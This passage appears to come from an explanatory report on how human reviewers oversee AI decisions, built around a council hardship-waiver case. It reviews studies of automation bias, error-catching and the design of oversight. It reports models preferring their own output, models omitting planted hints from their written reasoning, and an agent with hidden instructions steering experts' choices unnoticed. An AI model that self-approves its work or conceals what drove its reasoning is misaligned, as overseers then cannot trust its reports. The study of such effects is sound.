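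That human figure comes from comparing the preferred choice with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who chose. It applies only to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for clear preferences. Before discussion and selection, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely above chance. Limited time may have contributed to the low agreement. A reader commenting on *TASTE* put the time at about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and suggested that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

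The best score, 60%, could also plausibly be luck. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would score outside the range from 40% to 60% about one time in 20, and Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% when it was allowed more reasoning, which is some evidence of real ability. But reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

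In August 2026, the month TASTE appeared, Anthropic reported that AI agents had devised better methods than 28 experienced researchers for reducing ten specific faults in models. Those faults could be scored, so the agents could test whether a method worked. The contrast with TASTE suggests that models' success at research depends heavily on having such a measure.

Models show a related pattern in economics. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, put 885 questions from a long-running survey of leading economists to 15 models. The best model matched the economists' most common answer about 65% of the time, and models did worse where the economists disagreed. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because if only 40% of economists choose the most common answer, an economist picked at random has only a 40% chance of matching it. The models' confidence is harder to justify. It averaged 7.5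 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the economists, and Grok 4.1 averaged 8.4 despite having the lowest match rate.

Epoch's later tests give a council reason not to try to save money by asking the drafting model to check its own letter. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of its tasks. The models tended to rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Such a model would probably approve the sentence about savings because it had written it. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

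### The next case

Mitchell's objection to the pragmatic position is that a right answer reached for the wrong reason gives no assurance that the next answer will be right. She told Quanta Magazine that people want the right reason "so you can trust these things". A model that tests for low savings instead of hardship may recommend the correct result for a hundred claimants and then the wrong one for Mrs Lowe.

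This objection has little force against a proof, because Lean checks each new proof from the beginning and nobody has to trust the model's record. It matters when people check some outputs and rely on the rest, but even then they don't always need to know the mechanism to trust the system. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told the magazine that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Repeated testing can measure reliability if the answers can be checked, the test cases resemble future ones, and the system stays the same.

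Suppose the council uses the model to apply only the hardship test, and officers check the result on 300 randomly chosen files. If they find no mistakes, the council can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. That still allows for nearly 100 mistakes in 10,000 files. The sample can also miss rare cases. If one claimant in 500 has savings set aside for a headstone, the 300 files will probably include no such claimant.

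Knowing why a model gives its answers helps the council choose which cases to test. An officer who suspects that the model is using savings as a shortcut can collect 50 files in which people in hardship have more than £1,000. If the model gets those right, the officer has much less reason for the suspicion. Gürdal and Torul looked for a different shortcut, memorised answers, by comparing questions from before and after the end of each model's training data. Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors rose sharply on the newer questions, while Claude 3 Haiku's showed no significant change, a difference that an average over all the questions would have hidden.

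None of this works for the decision that follows the hardship test. The officers could run the same 300 files through the model and count how often its recommendation matched their own, but that would measure only agreement. To count mistakes, the council would need to know which of the 300 people should have had their debts waived.

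## What human reviewers of AI decisions catch and miss

A council can count mistakes on the hardship test because that test has a right answer. Suppose a model applies it to 1,000 files and gets 50 wrong. An officer then reviews every file, corrects 20 of the mistakes and misses the other 30. The officer also overturns 4% of the 950 correct results, or 38 files. The council ends up with 68 wrong results, 18 more than without the review.

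### When review adds mistakes

Let e be the share of results the model gets wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right results that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if f is below

c × e/(1 − e)

For this officer the limit is 0.40 × 0.05/0.95, or about 2.1%. The officer could have overturned 20 correct results without doing net harm, but overturned 38. When a test has only two possible results, the same condition means that more than half of a reviewer's overrides must be right, and only 20 of this officer's 58 were.

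The limit depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. If it got 20% of files wrong, the same officer could overturn up to 10% of the right results before doing net harm. If it got 1% wrong, the limit would be 0.4%, or about four of every 990 right results. So a reviewer who improved on one model's results may do net harm with a more accurate model, even when working just as carefully.

Counting mistakes treats them all as equally bad, but the council may think some are worse than others. Suppose all 20 corrections help people whom the model had wrongly found not to be in hardship, and all 38 new mistakes favour people who should have failed the test. If the council thinks wrongly failing someone is twice as bad as wrongly passing them, the corrections count for 40 and the new mistakes for 38, so the review is barely worthwhile. Somebody has to choose that ratio, just as somebody chose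 the 0.60 threshold for the repayment score.

Automation bias lowers c, because it can lead a reviewer to follow wrong advice or overlook a problem that the machine did not flag. Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, is a reluctance to use a machine's advice even when it is good, and it raises f. An officer who signs everything has a c and an f of zero, so the council pays for the review and keeps all 50 mistakes. An experiment that measures only how many errors people catch can't establish whether their review helps, because it leaves out f.

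### How experts treat a machine's answer

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was wrong, and the mistake was easy to see because a checklist stated which of the five answers were correct. In one version four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the other only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had proposed the 5, and others that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

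| Proposed mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average distance from fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers stayed further from the fair mark if they thought an AI had proposed it. The difference was 0.20 points (14%) in the raw averages and 0.30 points (22%) after Goulas and colleagues adjusted for differences between the teachers and their counties. When the proposed mark was too lenient, thinking an AI had proposed it made no detectable difference.

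The label's effect was small compared with how far the teachers' marks were from the correct one. They had a checklist that gave them the correct mark, yet they were still 1.4 to 1.9 points away from it on average. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of this gap to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. No group marked the exercise without seeing a proposed mark, so the size of the anchoring effect is unknown.

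Their explanation for the label's effect is less convincing. They calculate that teachers' belief in the AI's ability accounts for about 73% of it, but they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's. The teachers gave those ratings after marking, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the source to fit the mark they had given. The label's effect seemed larger among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

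A mistaken refusal to Mrs Lowe would be too harsh. Reviewers would also find it harder to spot than a wrong mark, because they have no checklist showing which sentences in the letter are correct.

Skill doesn't reliably protect reviewers from error. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers. The six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Six is a small group, but the site also describes an experiment in which estate agents' valuations followed a manipulated asking price as closely as students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it and cited the property's features and the neighbourhood.

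### Following an agent without mentioning it

Those experiments concern answers that were wrong. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a study of choices on which experts can reasonably disagree. People usually assume that the expert still makes such choices and the AI only helps. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to work out whether an advice programme for farms had raised productivity, and whether a fictional cooperative should expand or end the programme. Each worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs.

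The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible methods. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists them: whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which statistical comparison to use, which farms to include, and whether large farms should count for more. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

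On the four methods, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had had no influence. An analyst whose agent favoured crop yield per hectare would therefore choose that measure about 86% of the time, while one whose agent favoured the alternative would choose crop yield about 14% of the time. The difference is 72 percentage points, so in at least 72 of every 100 choices, a different coin toss would have led the analyst to a different method.

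Afterwards, most of the analysts accurately remembered what they had chosen, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. This resembles the planted-hint tests, in which models often left the hint out of their written reasoning. An officer who signs a letter drafted with a model might give good reasons for refusing Mrs Lowe and sincerely believe they came from reading her file, even if they came from the model.

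Because both options were defensible, the 86% figure measures deference, not missed errors. Some analysts may have been persuaded by an honest argument, as they might have been by a colleague's. Analysts were also 17 points more likely to choose a final recommendation when the agent preferred it, but that difference could be due to chance. KIberblick adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

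Working with the agent also reduced errors and saved time. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious faults in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The agent helped experts avoid checkable mistakes, but it also settled most of the choices that nobody could check. A council could see fewer errors on the hardship test while, over the same months, letting the model take over how hardship is weighed against fault.

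How people divide the work with AI also matters. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test, so they would look better if judged on output alone, but they were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced, and they finished less of the test.

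### Why fluent reasons can weaken a check

A draft letter frames the case before the officer has formed a view of it. The draft refusal to Mrs Lowe starts with her failure to report the death, then discusses her savings. An officer who reads the draft first will probably ask whether anything excuses that failure. An officer who starts with her request might ask whether she had any reason to think the council already knew about the death.

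Early choices of this kind may matter more than the conclusion. Herdagdelen and colleagues found that they could predict 82% of the final recommendations from the agent's preferences on the four methods alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. If the result is confirmed, an officer who reads a model's summary of a file and then decides freely may already have accepted the model's choice of what matters.

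Reviewers can also easily miss what a letter leaves out. Nothing in the refusal would remind the officer of the registrar. *Anthropic Study Reveals Users Skip Critical Checks on AI-Generated Code* (Dicki, 2026) reports on Anthropic's study of 9,830 conversations with Claude from January 2026. When Claude produced a finished item such as a document or a program, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to identify missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. These differences are small, and the polish of the output may not have caused them, since people may ask for a finished document only after they have sorted out the details.

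Reasons can also make a letter look as if somebody has already checked it. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people could consult evidence before accepting or rejecting an AI's advice. They agreed with the AI in 50% of the trials in which they said they had used the evidence and in 64% of the others. When they skipped the evidence, they most often said they had relied on the AI's explanation (59%), ahead of its verdict (48%) and their own knowledge (27%). These answers suggest that many people treat an explanation as a substitute for evidence. However, people may look at evidence mainly when they already doubt the advice, and agreeing with the AI less often doesn't mean they were right more often.

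Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes the most direct comparison, a study in which evaluators saw a model's recommendations with or without an explanation and decided which early business ideas deserved to go further. Adding an explanation written by a language model eliminated an improvement in their decisions. The effect was strongest when the model recommended rejection. Evaluators who read the explanation became more willing to reject, so they let through fewer poor ideas but turned down substantially more that experts would have kept. As with the Greek teachers, the evaluators deferred more when the answer was harsh, which gives a council reason to check refusals more closely than waivers.

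People may also trust reasons because they like them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose between AI advisers. One gave reasons that matched the participant's values but reached a different decision, and another reached the participant's decision for different reasons. Participants chose the adviser with the agreeable reasons 10.1% more often. That preference shrank by 9.7% when choosing an adviser for new tasks. An officer who cares about public funds might similarly read a letter about protecting them less critically, whatever the decision.

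AI explanations can also help people. The Behavioural Insights Team tested AI advice on 3,793 adults in the UK and the US in August 2025. Its paper *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) reports that an AI can slow people down when their first instinct is wrong but can also supply "a specious rationale for an unsound choice". In one scenario, the AI reduced the sunk cost bias, the tendency to stick with something because one has already paid for it. The effect depended on the AI's design and on which bias was involved.

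### The layout people like and the layout that works

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, measured how often people caught errors and how often they raised false alarms. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems and write out its working in six formats. They planted a single mistake, such as a wrong sum or a false premise, in some of the working. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, had to find the faulty step or say there was none.

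Lim and colleagues report the first four columns of this table. The last column applies their rates to the 1,000 files with 50 mistakes, assuming that reviewers correct every mistake they find and that every false alarm leads to a wrong override.

| Format of the working | Preferred it overall | Found the faulty step | False alarms on correct working | Mistakes left in 1,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
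| Step by step | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | About 75 |
| A plan, then the steps | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | About 204 |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | About 202 |

People most liked the format that gave a plan followed by the steps, but they found far fewer mistakes in it than in plain step-by-step working. They most often named the series of smaller problems as best for critical evaluation, although it led them to raise the most false alarms. A council that asked its officers which layout they found most helpful could easily choose one that made their checking less accurate.

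These percentages come from few judgements, because each person looked for mistakes only once in each format. The false-alarm rates of 19.2% and 7.7% match five and two false alarms out of 26 judgements each, a difference that chance could easily produce. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between finding 95.5% and 57.1% of the mistakes. All the working came from one model, on problems that it had solved correctly in every format.

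The last column shows a risk more than it predicts an outcome. Even with the best format, the reviewers would leave the council with more mistakes than it started with. They found 95.5% of mistakes, so they could wrongly override up to 5.0% of correct results without adding mistakes overall, but their false-alarm rate was 7.7%. In practice, an officer who suspected a step was wrong would look again before overturning the result, which would prevent many wrong overrides. Mistakes were also far more common in the experiment than the council's rate of 5% of files, which probably made people both more alert and more suspicious.

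Participants did not agree much about which step mattered most, either. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Du and colleagues found that language models also struggle to identify the important steps by reading them, so an officer cannot count on finding the decisive sentence of a letter just by reading it.

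### When explanations help

Lim and colleagues cite two conditions under which explanations help. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that an explanation improves decisions only when it lets people verify the answer. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had argued in 2023 that people will verify only if the effort is low enough. They studied this with mazes in which an AI proposed an exit and, in some versions, explained its answer by drawing a route. Solving a large maze takes a while, but checking whether a drawn route crosses a wall takes seconds. On the hardest mazes, people who saw the route were less likely to accept a wrong exit than people who saw only the AI's answer. The explanation made much less difference on easy mazes, which people could solve themselves with little effort.

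An explanation is useful when checking it takes less effort than redoing the task. This may be why step-by-step working did well in Lim and colleagues' experiment, since a reader can check a line such as "30 × 60 = 1,800" without understanding the rest. A plan gives the reader a second description of the same reasoning to compare with the first.

Part of Mrs Lowe's letter could work this way. Suppose the model writes: "Income after priority debts, £210. Applicable amount, £235. Shortfall, £25. Limit, £11.25. Hardship proven." An officer can check this by opening her bank statements and the benefit rates, comparing two figures and doing two short calculations. Without that line, finding and adding up her debts might take half an hour. The line also exposes the error in the original draft, because it has no place for her savings.

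"We have considered all your circumstances" doesn't save an officer work in this way. The officer can test whether the recipient's circumstances support a refusal only by considering them, which is the whole task. An explanation therefore doesn't make it easier to check the parts of the letter that read most like judgement.

### Oversight on paper

Many laws and official policies rely on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising which outputs are wrong. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems, because having a reviewer seems to address the risk, and the reviewer takes the blame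 if something goes wrong.

Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that its reviewers can do their job, before the public and its representatives approve the system. This goes further than the legal requirements for reviewers' knowledge and authority, since an officer can have both and still catch only 20 of 50 mistakes.

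Research on teams of people and AI considerably supports Green's first criticism. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to decide between options. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI tended to improve the results, and when the AI was better, adding people tended to make them worse. We would expect the second result from the arithmetic, because most overrides of a good system are wrong unless the reviewer is very selective. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they involve older systems than a council would use now.

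Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, found that teams of people with AI help were better than AI-led teams at assessing whether social science results could be reproduced, but no better than teams working without AI.

Reviewers can help, so Green's criticism would be too strong if it meant that they never can. The teachers moved the harsh mark about halfway to the fair one, and the readers of step-by-step working found nearly every planted mistake. A council controls the things that affect what reviewers catch: which cases they see, in what order, and what they have to check them against.

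### Ways to organise review

One way to keep a draft from shaping an officer's view of a case is to make the officer decide before reading it. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar measures, making people wait for the AI's answer and making them ask to see it. These people followed wrong advice less often than people who got a recommendation with an explanation, though they also liked the designs less. But if deciding a file takes 30 minutes and reading a draft takes five, deciding first raises the work on 1,000 files from about 83 hours to at least 500, and the model no longer saves the council any time.

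Deciding first also fails if the officer then defers to the AI. In Herdagdelen and colleagues' study, analysts who had already taken a side switched 53 percentage points more often when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. A first decision is therefore useful mainly if the officer writes it down and someone reviews the cases where it changed. According to 凤凰网, Herdagdelen and colleagues have suggested that the agent could ask for the user's view before giving its own, or present the strongest case for both sides.

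Checking the draft against its sources takes less work, since the officer reads only the documents that the draft relies on. The support for this method is weaker, because people in the experiment on AI advice chose when to look at the evidence. Its main flaw is that a list of sources leads the officer only to what the model used. Every citation in the refusal could be accurate, and the officer would still not learn about the headstone. Turner recommends asking how the conclusion would change under the alternatives, which partly makes up for this flaw. For example, the officer could ask what the letter would say if Mrs Lowe had honestly believed that the registrar would tell the council.

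Rerunning the model with a fact removed takes little computing, but somebody has to write sensible edits and interpret the counts, so doing this for each claimant would be a poor use of time. It makes more sense when the council first adopts a model, and again whenever the supplier updates it or a manager changes its instructions. None of the experiments on reviewers gave them such counts, so whether officers would use them well is unknown.

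To measure how well its officers catch errors, the council puts files with known mistakes into the normal queue, as Lim and colleagues did with their problems, and counts how many the officers find. The practice may also keep the officers alert. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Airport security software projects pictures of weapons onto X-rays of real bags partly for this reason. It is less certain that people reading files also miss more errors when errors are rare.

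A test of this kind gives only a rough figure. An officer who finds eight of 20 planted mistakes could have a true rate anywhere between about 19% and 64%. Wrong overrides are even harder to measure this way, because the limit in the example was only 2.1%. Among 100 files known to be correct, an officer at the limit would overturn about two and the harmful officer about four, and chance could easily reverse that order. Officers who expect traps may also become too suspicious and overturn more correct results. The council also has to make sure no planted letter reaches a claimant.

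An audit can measure how often overrides are right with much less work. A second officer decides a sample of the overridden files without seeing what the model or the first officer decided. If fewer than half of the overrides on the hardship test are right, review is adding more mistakes than it removes. The second officer should also decide some files that nobody overrode, since these include the mistakes the first officer missed.

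Audits are especially good at detecting systematic faults. Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that its computer system had made without human involvement and concluded that 93% were wrong. A random sample of 20 would almost certainly have exposed the problem. But the agency did the review after accusing people of fraud, and an audit always comes too late for some of the people whose cases it covers. When the decision is whether to grant a waiver, an audit can measure only how often two officers agree.

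Sending officers a selection of cases uses their time better than having them review every case. Suppose the council picks out 200 of the 1,000 files, and these contain 30 of the model's 50 mistakes. The officer from the first example, who corrects 40% of mistakes and overturns 4% of correct results, now reviews only these 200. The officer corrects 12 mistakes and adds about seven, so the total falls from 50 to about 45, whereas reviewing everything raised it to 68. The same officer gets a better result because 15% of the selected files contain a mistake, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

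The difficulty is choosing the 200. A model can decline to answer when it is unsure, and *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports an experiment on how this affects experts. Before any abstentions, the two groups of experts accepted the AI's advice at similar rates. The group that then saw it abstain accepted 67.2% of its later advice, while acceptance fell to 41.4% in the group that received advice every time. The group that saw abstentions also reached the right answer more often. However, the advice in the reported comparison either corrected an expert's wrong answer or made no difference to a right one. The experiment therefore suggests that abstention preserves useful trust, but not that it helps experts reject bad advice.

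A model also can't abstain because of a fact it has no indication of. If it has learned in training that savings rule out hardship, it may give the wrong result with high confidence. So the council should select files by features that a clerk or a simple program can identify, such as a recent death, illness, proven hardship or a sum of money whose purpose nobody has recorded. The Greek teachers would probably agree, since three in four of those with reservations about AI grading said that it overlooks individual circumstances or raises other moral concerns, with examples including illness, learning difficulties and neglect at home. This method misses claimants whose circumstances don't appear in the file in any form. The council can catch some of them by asking every claimant the same few questions before it decides and by auditing a sample of the files it did not select.

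### Reviewing Mrs Lowe's request

The best-supported of these measures are selecting cases, making the checkable parts quick to check, and having officers decide first where judgement is needed. Together they would take far less time than a full review of every file. If 200 of the 1,000 files get a 30-minute decision and the other 800 get a two-minute check of the hardship figures, the work takes about 127 hours.

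Mrs Lowe's file would be among the 200 because of the bereavement, the proven hardship and the unexplained £2,000. The officer would start with her request and the council's records, without seeing the model's draft. A one-line calculation of Mrs Lowe's income and shortfall could be visible from the beginning, since the officer can check it against the bank statements. The officer would then answer a question on the form about what is missing, which should lead them to ring Mrs Lowe and find out what the savings are for and what the registrar told her.

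Next, the officer would record a provisional decision and its main reasons before opening the draft. The draft may contain useful information, such as two different dates for the death or a similar case from last year. It may also contain the claim that her savings rule out hardship, which the officer can recognise as wrong because they have already done the test.

If the officer had decided to waive the debt and then changed to a refusal, they would have to record on the form the fact or argument that changed their mind. A colleague would read the file with both sets of reasons, without knowing which came from the model, and decide independently. If the colleague also refused, the manager would have some assurance that the officer hadn't changed the decision because of the draft's wording alone. If the colleague chose the waiver, the manager would have to settle the disagreement about how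 much hardship counts against fault, and sign the letter explaining the decision to Mrs Lowe.
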